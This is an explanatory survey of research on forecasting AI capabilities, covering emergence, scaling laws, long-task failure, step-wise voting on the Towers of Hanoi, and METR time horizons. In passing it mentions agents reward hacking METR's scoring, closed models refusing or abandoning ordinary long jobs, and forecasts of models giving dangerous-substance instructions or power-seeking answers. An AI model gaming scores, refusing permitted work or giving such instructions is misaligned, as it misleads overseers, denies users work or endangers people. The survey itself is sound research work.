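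Some of the abruptness seems to happen inside the model during training. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained many copies of a model on addition, changing only the random starting conditions. At many sizes, the copies split into a group that could handle longer sums and a group that did badly. A developer who trains one model at each size might see a smooth rise or a sudden jump, depending on luck. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces several abilities to attention patterns, which determine what earlier text a model draws on at each step. When the researchers copied the learned patterns into an earlier version of the same model, the ability appeared early. Larger models learned the patterns sooner and in more of their training runs, so they were more likely to have the ability at a given point in training.

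### Forecasting from smaller models

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict a sudden jump in ability using only models too small to show it. They fine-tuned small models (trained them further on examples of one task) and found that the ability then appeared at a smaller model size. The more examples they used, the smaller that size was. They fitted a curve to this shift and extended it down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the size at which the ability would appear without fine-tuning.

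Snell and colleagues fitted the curve on models with 3 billion parameters that scored near chance, then checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. The predictions were accurate on all four benchmarks, but only over a short range. On MMLU, the method worked using models trained on about 4.3 times less computation than the first model to show the ability. The figure was 3.9 for school mathematics problems and only about two for tests of common sense and grammar. Where smaller models are already improving steadily, OpenAI has forecast scores across a thousandfold difference in computation. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may predict less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

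*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) compared the scores of about 100 existing models across many benchmarks, which is cheaper than training new models. Several abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly followed smooth S-shaped curves that could be predicted from small models. Scores on simpler tests also predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent. This is encouraging evidence that success on small tasks can predict success on longer ones, but GPT-4 was already public, so the forecast did not have to anticipate a new kind of model.

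Work from 2025 casts more doubt on such curves. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reanalysed data from earlier studies and found that scores on a task usually followed no predictable law. Some rose abruptly, some fell before rising, and some showed no trend. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) cite a figure as low as 39% for the share of tasks that scale reliably. They add that choosing the measure carefully reduces the irregularity but does not remove it.

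A forecast's reliability also depends on how far it extrapolates. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used a family of eight models to forecast how often the largest would solve school mathematics problems. The forecasts were unstable until they included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the largest one's computation.

Lourie and colleagues are more hopeful about forecasting the loss. They fitted an accurate, smooth law to models with as few as 4 million parameters when they tried 256 combinations of training settings at each size, but could not fit a usable one with 4 or 16. They caution that extending even a good law to much larger models compounds small errors. They also assume, following earlier work, that models with the same loss on the same training data have the same abilities, even when nobody can say beforehand what those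 abilities are. A developer could therefore forecast quite accurately how well the next model will predict text and still not know which new tasks it will do.

Another approach is to look inside a model for the parts that an ability needs. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small models with identical settings and different random starts. The study tracked induction, which lets a model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the text and depends on a simpler component that attends to the previous token. The time at which this component formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models acquired induction, typically 15% of the training run in advance. In an artificial language where the component was useful for other reasons, its formation gave a false alarm in all ten runs that could not develop induction. Adding a second signal removed the false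 alarms. The method works only when researchers already know an ability's precursor, so it cannot forecast an ability that nobody has thought to look for.

A forecasting method that has worked can fail when developers change how they train models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes judges that tried to predict the abilities of models six months newer by comparing pairs of transcripts from tests on which models already scored near the top. The transcripts contained useful signals, but the judges underestimated the mathematical ability of the reasoning models of early 2025, which developers had trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The judges' reference models predated this change in training.

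### Forecasting rare behaviour from many samples

The multiplication that makes a perfect answer rare also makes at least one failure likely over many attempts. If a model does something harmful with probability q on each request, the chance that it does so at least once in n independent requests is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is one in 10,000, this chance is about 1% over 100 requests and 63% over 10,000. A test with a few hundred questions can therefore miss a behaviour that is almost certain to occur when millions of people use the model.

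Much of the danger comes from the few requests most likely to produce the behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability of the behaviour for each test request, including those the model usually refused. They found that the highest probabilities grow predictably as the number of requests increases. By fitting a line, on a suitable scale, to the ten highest values in a small test, they could estimate the highest probability in a much larger set.

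They tried this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Using 900 requests to forecast the risk over 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. They also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, though these answers may not reflect what a model would do when acting freely. These forecasts are mostly about how a model will behave rather than when a larger model will gain a new ability, since a model that sometimes gives the instructions already has the knowledge.

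The method assumes that the test requests resemble the ones people will send. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes the same kind of forecast for unseen requests, but its test has the same limitation because it used 30% of a set of 7,725 requests (309 questions with 25 paraphrases each) to forecast the other 70%. Real attackers change their requests in response to the model's refusals, and ordinary users find new uses for a model as it improves. Jones and colleagues left such shifts for later work. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many requests as the test, whereas widely used models receive billions of requests a day.

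## Why long chains of steps fail, and when they need not

The multiplication that makes a perfect long sum rare also applies to tasks in which each step depends on the one before. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, the formula pⁿ gives it a 37% chance of finishing 100 steps and about one chance in 23,000 of finishing 1,000. Short tests would make such an agent look excellent. Actual success rates can be lower than the formula predicts, because one mistake may make later steps harder. They can also be much higher if something catches mistakes before they spread.

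### The Towers of Hanoi

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes on the first peg. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs, 255 for eight and 1,048,575 for twenty. Adding discs makes the task longer without changing the rules, so the puzzle is a convenient way to study the effect of a task's length.

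In June 2025, a team at Apple asked reasoning models to write out every move in the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, *The Illusion of Thinking*). The models included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3-mini and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The team collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move, and a single illegal move made the whole answer a failure. Claude solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi almost every time. The models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs and soon reached zero. R1 still solved 18% of the eight-disc puzzles but failed at nine.

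Multiplying the success rates of individual moves does not explain such a steep fall. A model that solved 95% of five-disc puzzles would solve about 66% of eight-disc puzzles if its error rate per move stayed the same. Either the moves became less reliable in longer puzzles or the models approached long puzzles differently. Shojaee and colleagues noticed that the models wrote less reasoning once a puzzle was too hard for them. Even when the prompt included the solution method, performance collapsed at about the same point.

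Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the test had measured how much a model would write. A move takes about ten tokens, so Apple's limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 discs but not 13. Most models failed before nine discs, well inside that limit, and Lawsen argues that they cut their answers short before they had to. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics.

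Shojaee and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper that the models went wrong long before they ran out of room. With ten discs the solution takes 1,023 moves, and the first wrong move typically came within the first 100. That is a good answer to the claim that the models failed for lack of space. The program-writing result still matters for judging what an AI could get done, since an agent with access to a computer would write the program. But it shows only that the models knew the method, not that they could carry it out by hand for a thousand moves.

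To test whether the output limit explained the collapse, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position where the last one ended. The model still struggled at around eight discs, so output limits explain only part of the collapse. Two copies of the model working in conversation began to struggle at four discs. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without making progress.

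The same team repeated another of Apple's puzzles, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Apple had scored models on versions with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat, which Lawsen pointed out are impossible to solve. When the team used solvable versions, Gemini reliably took 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat, which needs up to 200 correct moves. It had much more trouble with four or five pairs and three seats, which takes far fewer moves but can be solved in far fewer ways. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of difficulty across different tasks, and sometimes even within one puzzle.

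### Voting on every step

In November 2025, a team mostly from Cognizant AI Lab solved the twenty-disc puzzle without an error (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length, and gave each move to a fresh copy of it. Each copy received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. It saw no other past moves, so a long history could not confuse it.

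Splitting the task this way creates more than a million steps, any of which could fail, so the team added a voting rule. For each step, the system keeps asking fresh copies for an answer until one answer has k more votes than any other. It then accepts that answer and goes on to the next step. If k is 3, voting can end at three votes to none, four to one, five to two and so on.

The chance that the wrong answer wins a step follows from a short argument. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and that all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, with j wrong votes and j + k right ones. Its probability is pʲ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʲ. Swapping every vote turns it into a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability pʲ(1 − p)ʲ⁺ᵏ. The first is (p ÷ (1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second. Every winning sequence has a mirror image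 of this kind, so the same ratio gives the odds for the whole race, and the right answer wins the step with probability

pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.99, the odds on a single vote are 99 to 1. Requiring a lead of two raises them to 99 × 99 to 1, and each further vote of lead multiplies them by 99 again. The chance of finishing without an error is the step probability raised to the power of the number of steps, which is 1,048,575 for twenty discs:

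| Lead required (k) | Odds that the right answer wins a step | Wrong steps to expect in the whole task | Chance of no errors at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 99 to 1 | 10,486 | practically none |
| 2 | 9,801 to 1 | 107 | practically none |
| 3 | 970,299 to 1 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 96,059,601 to 1 | 0.01 | 99% |

Raising the chance of success from 34% to 99% takes little extra computation. With a lead of four, a step needs a little over four votes on average, so the whole task takes about four times as much computation as without voting. The required lead grows very slowly with the length of the task. At this error rate, raising it by one vote is enough for a task a hundred times as long.

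GPT-4.1-mini was more than 99% accurate on this puzzle, with an error rate of about one in a thousand on ordinary short responses. The team found that a lead of three would be enough. They also discarded responses longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because overlong responses were much more likely to be wrong.

Voting works here because it happens at every step. If each copy wrote out a long stretch of moves, the results would rarely match exactly, so the votes would be split among many different answers. At 99% accuracy per move, a block of 1,000 moves is correct only about once in 23,000 attempts. By the team's formula, voting on blocks of that size would cost more than ten thousand times as much as voting on single moves.

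This result makes it harder to say how long a task a model can manage. GPT-4.1-mini would almost certainly fail within a few thousand moves on its own, but it completed a million inside the voting system. The capability threshold for the long task, meaning the level of ability at which an AI can first do it, depended on how engineers arranged the copies of the model. Someone who tested the model only by itself would have underestimated the limit by several orders of magnitude.

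### Which large tasks fit the conditions

The formula assumes that only one wrong answer competes with the right one. This is cautious, since wrong votes spread over several answers are easier to beat. The method requires the right answer to be more likely than any single wrong one.

It also assumes that errors are independent and equally common on every step, which was nearly true of the puzzle. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled steps, no step produced an error both times. But in the full run, more steps than expected got two wrong answers on their first two votes, and step 10,241 took 18 votes to settle, far more than any other. Nobody could explain why a few steps were so much harder.

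One such step can ruin the whole task. Suppose that on one step out of the million, the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With a required lead of four votes, the wrong answer wins that step 84% of the time, and requiring a larger lead makes this more likely. Meyerson and colleagues suggest varying the wording of the prompt or using different models, which would help if the error came from a quirk of one prompt or model, but not if all the models had learned the same mistake.

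The remaining condition is that somebody knows the steps in advance. The team distinguishes execution (following a plan) from insight (working out the plan), and their main experiment tested only execution. In a preliminary extension, agents also proposed ways to split up a problem and voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system always multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly, and it solved 95% of six-digit problems. But these problems have a single right answer and a natural way to break them down.

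Calculations of this kind suit the method well. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a later example, in which a model had to compute MD5, a standard digital fingerprint of a file, through 196 dependent operations. One model directed the calculation while separate copies worked out each operation three times, and the majority answer went forward. The copies occasionally made arithmetic slips, such as subtracting the wrong multiple of a large number, which an independent second attempt usually avoids.

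Replacing the US tax agency's master file meets almost none of the conditions. Nobody can list the steps at the start, because part of the job is finding out what the old code does. Two correct programs can differ in almost every line, so counting identical answers would not find a majority. Copies of one model may all misread the same undocumented rule. An attack on an unfamiliar company network has a similar problem, even if it takes only 32 steps, because the intruder must take each step to learn the next. Scientific research has this problem to a greater degree. Clerical work under settled rules, such as sorting millions of claims into categories, is much more like the puzzle.

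Meyerson and colleagues also think the approach could be safer than building stronger models, because each copy sees very little, has one narrow job and is easy to audit. This is plausible for a copy that moves one disc, though safe copies do not guarantee a safe group. Voting tests whether the copies agree, so it would miss a tendency that they all share but their developers did not intend. Whether the system does what its users want then depends mostly on who wrote the steps.

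### How much failure length alone explains

*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) identifies at least three possible reasons why an agent does badly on a long task. The task may have more steps, each no harder than those in a shorter task. It may contain harder steps. Or the agent's earlier work may have made later steps harder, for instance by leaving the code in a bad state or filling the model's input with distracting text. A poor result on a long task therefore doesn't by itself show that the agent cannot cope with length.

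To tell these apart, they propose a prediction built from short tests, called the product baseline. Testers split the long task into stages, each with its own check. They run the same agent on each stage separately, with all earlier stages already done correctly, and multiply the success rates. If an agent succeeds on each of four repairs 80% of the time, the baseline for all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. An agent that completes the whole job about 41% of the time has no special difficulty with length.

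Suppose the agent completes the job only 10% of the time. Peng and colleagues measure the gap with the horizon residual, the natural logarithm of the predicted rate divided by the observed rate. Here it is ln(0.41 ÷ 0.10), or 1.41, so the agent succeeded about a quarter as often as its short tests predicted. A residual near zero means the prediction was about right. A negative one means the agent did better than predicted, perhaps because it noticed and corrected its own mistakes.

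The residual shows that something beyond the number of steps went wrong, but not what. It can also be hard to estimate. By Peng and colleagues' approximate formula, 20 runs of each repair and 20 of the whole job would give a 95% range of roughly 0 to 2.8 for this example, too wide to rule out plain multiplication. With 100 runs of each, the range narrows to about 0.8 to 2.0. Most of the uncertainty comes from the whole job, which rarely succeeds and also takes the most resources to run.

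Of the reasons long tasks fail, the buildup of errors over many steps is the only one that ordinary short tests can reveal, if they measure reliability precisely enough. A near-perfect score is usually not precise enough. An agent that passes 100 short tests out of 100 could still have an error rate of 3%, since an agent with that rate would pass all 100 about 5% of the time. It would also finish a chain of 100 such steps only about 5% of the time, compared with 90% for an agent with an error rate of 0.1%. Measuring an error rate that low takes thousands of trials, which is easy with disc moves but very expensive with software projects.

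### When the steps themselves get harder

Longer tasks often include kinds of steps that short ones lack, such as planning, keeping track of several goals and checking earlier results. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks to see where agents fail. They defined a task's length as the fewest useful actions a perfect agent would need, so that an agent repeating a failed click 50 times would not turn a short task into a long one. They lengthened some tasks by inserting necessary steps and made others by joining several independent tasks. They collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude, covering websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

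Success fell sharply as tasks got longer, but at very different lengths for different kinds of task. Robot agents that reliably moved a single coloured cube could fail completely when a task needed three moves in a row, while web agents coped well with a similar number of steps. Compounding the failure rate of single moves cannot explain the robots' failure, because an agent that succeeds on 90% of single moves should manage three in a row 73% of the time. The length at which web agents failed would not have predicted the length at which robots did.

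The researchers also used a model to label the causes of failure, and its labels agreed well with a human expert's on 40 trial runs. In longer tasks, more of the failures came from bad planning and from forgetting earlier instructions. An instruction such as "do not invent personal information" is easier to forget after forty steps than after two. The labels describe what went wrong in each run and, as Peng and colleagues note, do not prove what caused it, but they suggest that short tests leave out some of the abilities that long tasks need. Short tests can reveal a harder step only if testers know the step exists and include it.

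*Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026), a study from NVIDIA, separated the effects of difficulty and length more cleanly by changing one at a time. It tested seven open-weight models on long lists of simple jobs, such as adding numbers or sorting short lists of codes. Making each job harder lowered accuracy by 39.9%. Lengthening the document from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, counting input and output together, lowered it by 62.8%. Accuracy was scored per item, so the drop doesn't just reflect longer documents having more chances for an error. The models were less accurate on the same kind of job when it came in a longer document.

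When sorting codes, the models often produced a correctly sorted list of the wrong codes, which suggests they failed because they had lost their place, even though they could still sort. At the longest length, the best model completed 17.1% of documents without an error, and four of the seven completed none correctly. Willette and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning wherever they could, and companies' closed models often refused the job or stopped early, so the figures don't show how the strongest agents would do. They recommend numbering the items, saving work in sections and splitting the job into smaller pieces, which is a mild version of what Meyerson and colleagues did with the discs.

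### When earlier work does the damage

Tests of software repair normally give the agent a clean copy of the program for every fault, whereas programmers build on their own earlier work. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference this makes, using 304 real faults from 54 Python projects. It arranged them in 100 chains, in the order in which the projects' programmers had fixed them, with the faults in each chain touching overlapping parts of the code. In one condition, the agent worked on each fault in a program that already contained correct repairs of all the earlier ones. In another, the program contained the agent's own earlier repairs, whether or not they were correct.

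Averaged over seven models and three ways of managing the agent's memory, the agents repaired 58.9% of faults when they started from correct code and 36.5% when they built on their own earlier work. The rate was lower on their own work in all 21 combinations of model and memory method. The faults were the same in both conditions, so harder faults cannot explain the gap. Letting the agent keep its conversation from earlier repairs barely changed the lower rate (36.9%), so the gap came mainly from the code.

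Jin and colleagues describe two ways an earlier repair can make a later one fail. In one project, the original programmers had changed four files to fix a fault, and the agent also rewrote three unrelated ones. The next fault involved two of those files, and all eight of its tests failed. In another project, the agent changed the two files named in the fault report but left out three supporting changes that the original repair had included. A later repair was correct in itself but failed because it relied on those changes. A reviewer who saw only the earlier repair in either project might well have accepted it.

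The figures for whole chains are surprisingly different. Agents repaired every fault in 20% of chains when given correct starting points, and in 17% when working on their own code. Peng and colleagues' formula gives a residual of only about 0.16 for those averages. The chains averaged three faults, and 58.9% cubed is about 20%, so ordinary multiplication explains most of the failures to complete a chain. Most of the lost repairs were probably in chains the agent would not have completed anyway, where one bad repair spoiled the ones that followed.

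Whether inherited damage matters therefore depends on what the user needs. Someone who needs every repair to work loses little more than the short tests predict, while someone who wants as many working repairs as possible loses more than a third of them. The small loss beyond the prediction may also be partly noise. Peng and colleagues cite an audit in which an AI judge disagreed with tests taken from the original projects on 32.4% of graded runs, compared with 1.4% for tests people had written for the purpose.

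The gap between separate and continuous work is wider for larger tasks. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of seven open-source projects, in five programming languages, into 98 milestones, each a group of changes that together add a working feature. Agents scored over 80% when they started each milestone from the correct version of the program. When they had to carry on from their own work, the best score was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6, and no model fully completed more than 13.37% of the milestones. The main scores give partial credit for adding features and keeping existing ones working, so they are not probabilities and can't be multiplied to give a product baseline.

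As the work went on, agents kept adding features at a steady rate, but they broke existing ones faster than they repaired them, and the unrepaired faults spread to later milestones until progress stalled. A test on a separate milestone checks only whether the agent can add the feature, because it starts from clean code without the earlier mistakes that cause this damage. A small test can detect the damage only if it starts from the agent's own unfinished work, as some of the repairs in ChainSWE did.

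An agent that noticed its own mistakes early could stop them from spreading. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested whether an agent's confidence could reveal early that a run was going wrong. Five open-weight models answered difficult research questions by searching the web, and stated their confidence at every step. At the end, a randomly chosen successful run had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed one about 85% of the time. Halfway through, the figure was at most 60%, where 50% would be chance. The agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so their confidence in the first was a poor predictor of the outcome.

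Li and colleagues found that letting a run finish and restarting it if confidence was low worked better than interrupting it. That suits a web search, because a failed run leaves nothing to undo. An agent that has been changing a shared program for weeks would also have to undo its changes, which requires a saved copy of the last good version and a test to identify that version.

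## METR's time horizon and the step from short tasks to long ones

Most benchmarks measure the share of tasks an AI completes. METR's time horizons instead measure tasks by how long they take humans, which puts a chore of a few seconds and a project of a full day on the same scale. Forecasters extend the trend in these horizons to tasks of weeks or months, making METR's chart the best-known basis for predicting success on large tasks from success on small ones.

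When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do, partly because they often write a program in one go. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the agent works for two hours.

### How METR computes a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In a three-second task, the agent picks the shell script out of four file names. In a nine-minute task, it fixes a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation. In an eight-hour task, it has to make a trading-strategy tester run about thirty times faster without losing any of its functions.

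METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts, so a task that one person finishes in one hour and another in four counts as a two-hour task. If METR has no reliable human time for a task, it usually uses an expert's estimate. The agent attempts each task about eight times in the original method and six in the current one, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

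METR next fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks towards failure on very long ones. If t is the human time for a task, the predicted chance of success is

1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β).

The fitting procedure finds the h and β that make the agent's passes and failures most probable. When t equals h the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 80% at a task length of h × (1/4)^(1/β). An agent with an h of two hours and a β of 1 would have an 80% horizon of 30 minutes, and would complete a third of four-hour tasks.

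Before publishing, METR checks the runs for reward hacking, where an agent passes by exploiting the scoring without doing the task. Human reviewers rescore the suspect runs. This makes the horizon a better measure of ability, but it also means that a long horizon is no evidence that an agent would behave well on a long task that nobody reviewed.

### The trend and the latest values

In 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of two seconds. By April 2025, o3 had reached 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 207 days on average, with a 95% range of 166 to 240 days. They calculated that if the trend continued, the 50% horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones but grew at almost the same rate.

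In early 2026, METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The estimated doubling time was 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, compared with 165 and 109 days on the old set, so part of the acceleration came from the change of tasks. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, though the model had not changed.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end ÷ lower end |
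|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes | 3 |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 13 |

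METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November 2026 and added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, published by the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reported that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

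### Why the old tasks ran out

To place an agent on its scale, METR needs tasks that the agent usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. By early 2026 the best models failed very few. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. No task was longer than 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left few that could show the upper limit of its ability. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein on the result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026 and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

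The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. That is about 3.7 doublings, or between 11 and 16 months of progress at the two rates METR measured in early 2026. A government that planned to bring in a safeguard at 40 hours could not have told from this measurement whether it was already late or still had a year.

Choices in the analysis also matter more near the edge of the task set. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. One of METR's researchers then tried other reasonable curves, which lowered those horizons by as much as 35%. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over seven. Four machine-learning tasks explain most of that drop. Opus 4.5's success rates on them ranged from 0% to 50%, while Opus 4.6 completed three of them every time and the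 fourth in 86% of attempts. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. The researcher suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

The human times are uncertain too. The same researcher estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest tasks on the list are probably overestimates, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be extreme partly because of error. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

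Growth in the time horizon is easier to measure than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, while every variation in the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon shifts by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. But if METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check, the error would not be uniform and the measured growth rate could be wrong.

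### Testing a constant risk of failure

The simplest explanation of why long tasks are harder is that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed this in 2025 and found that it fitted METR's early data well. An agent's chance of success would then have a half-life. An agent that completes half of all two-hour tasks would complete a quarter of four-hour tasks and an eighth of six-hour tasks. Its chance of completing a task of length t would be (1/2)^(t ÷ h), where h is the half-life. This is the formula for long chains, pⁿ, with minutes in place of steps.

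If this hypothesis is right, a model's 80% horizon should be 32% of its 50% horizon, because the chance of success is 80% when t = h × log₂(1 ÷ 0.8) = 0.32h. When GPT-5 came out, METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), a ratio of 18%. The half-life formula predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. For Opus 4.6, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, while METR's estimate was a little over one hour.

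Most of the gap probably comes from differences between tasks of the same length. If GPT-5 had an even chance on every task near its horizon, it would pass all six attempts or fail all six on only about 3% of them. On METR's tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it did so on about two thirds. The half-life formula predicts no more than 7%, even at the two ends of that range, where the chance is not quite even.

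Such differences can widen the gap between the two horizons. Suppose an agent faces the same risk of failure at every moment of a task, but its half-life is one hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its average success rate falls to 80% at about 40 minutes, because it already fails many of the tasks with the shorter half-life. The average doesn't fall to 50% until about three hours, because the agent still succeeds at most of the other tasks. The 80% horizon is therefore about 22% of the 50% horizon, within the range that Kwa and colleagues found for real models.

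The same pattern limits how much repeated attempts help. GPT-5 always failed about a third of METR's tasks in this range, so somebody who ran it six times and could recognise a correct result would get one for about two-thirds of tasks. If GPT-5 had an even chance on every task, the figure would be 98%.

The two curves also disagree about tasks far beyond the horizon, which matter most for this question. On a task of about 23 hours, ten times GPT-5's 50% horizon, a constant risk of failure gives a one in a thousand chance of success. METR's curve gives 13%, using the β of 0.8 implied by GPT-5's two horizons. The larger figure is more believable for a varied set of tasks, since some long jobs will happen to suit the AI. But it is an average over many kinds of task, so it doesn't show which long jobs those are.

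Some of the gap comes from METR's procedure. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit those failures only by sloping more gently everywhere. When METR's researcher changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Errors in the human times also flatten the curve, and they may explain some of GPT-5's uniform results. For example, a task that METR rated at two hours might really take a human 20 minutes. Errors that large are too uncommon in METR's data to explain most of those results.

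### How extrapolation has fared

Starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, a doubling time of 207 days gives about 13 hours by November 2026. METR measured about 40 hours, or a working week. A doubling time of 131 days gives almost exactly 40 hours, and one of 89 days gives about 170. METR used different tasks in November, so the comparison is loose, but the 2025 trend was clearly too slow and the steepest reading of the 2026 data was too fast.

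Forecasters close to the data also underestimated progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a longtime AI forecaster at METR, predicted that the best 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Within weeks, METR published a first estimate of 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, and she said her forecast was too low. In an informal poll of about a dozen METR staff, the average respondent gave a 68% chance that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32. November's figure is above both thresholds.

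*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth in time horizons would slow from about tenfold a year. It expected this to happen in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. A doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not arrived by November.

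Forecasts of faster progress did worse at the 80% success threshold. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, included a curve that put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of that year. In August, one of tdo's readers argued that GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes was strong evidence against that curve. In February 2026, METR's estimate for the best model was still about one hour.

A correct trend in human hours need not mean a steady gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks and estimated from the data how difficulty for an AI rises with the time humans need. Difficulty hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth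 in time horizons between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from crossing this range. Above 30 minutes the relationship is close to the straight line that METR assumes, which supports the method for tasks of up to a day or so. Nobody knows whether it holds for month-long tasks, which may include kinds of difficulty that no one-day task has.

### Work that a computer cannot score

METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can grade them. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that this makes them too unrealistic to support conclusions about jobs, since few of them involve a penalty for mistakes or require dealing with other people. Kwa and colleagues had tested part of this objection by rating their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty and limited resources. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved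 at a similar rate on both. This is some evidence that the trend holds for messier work, although even the messiest task had to have an answer that a program could check.

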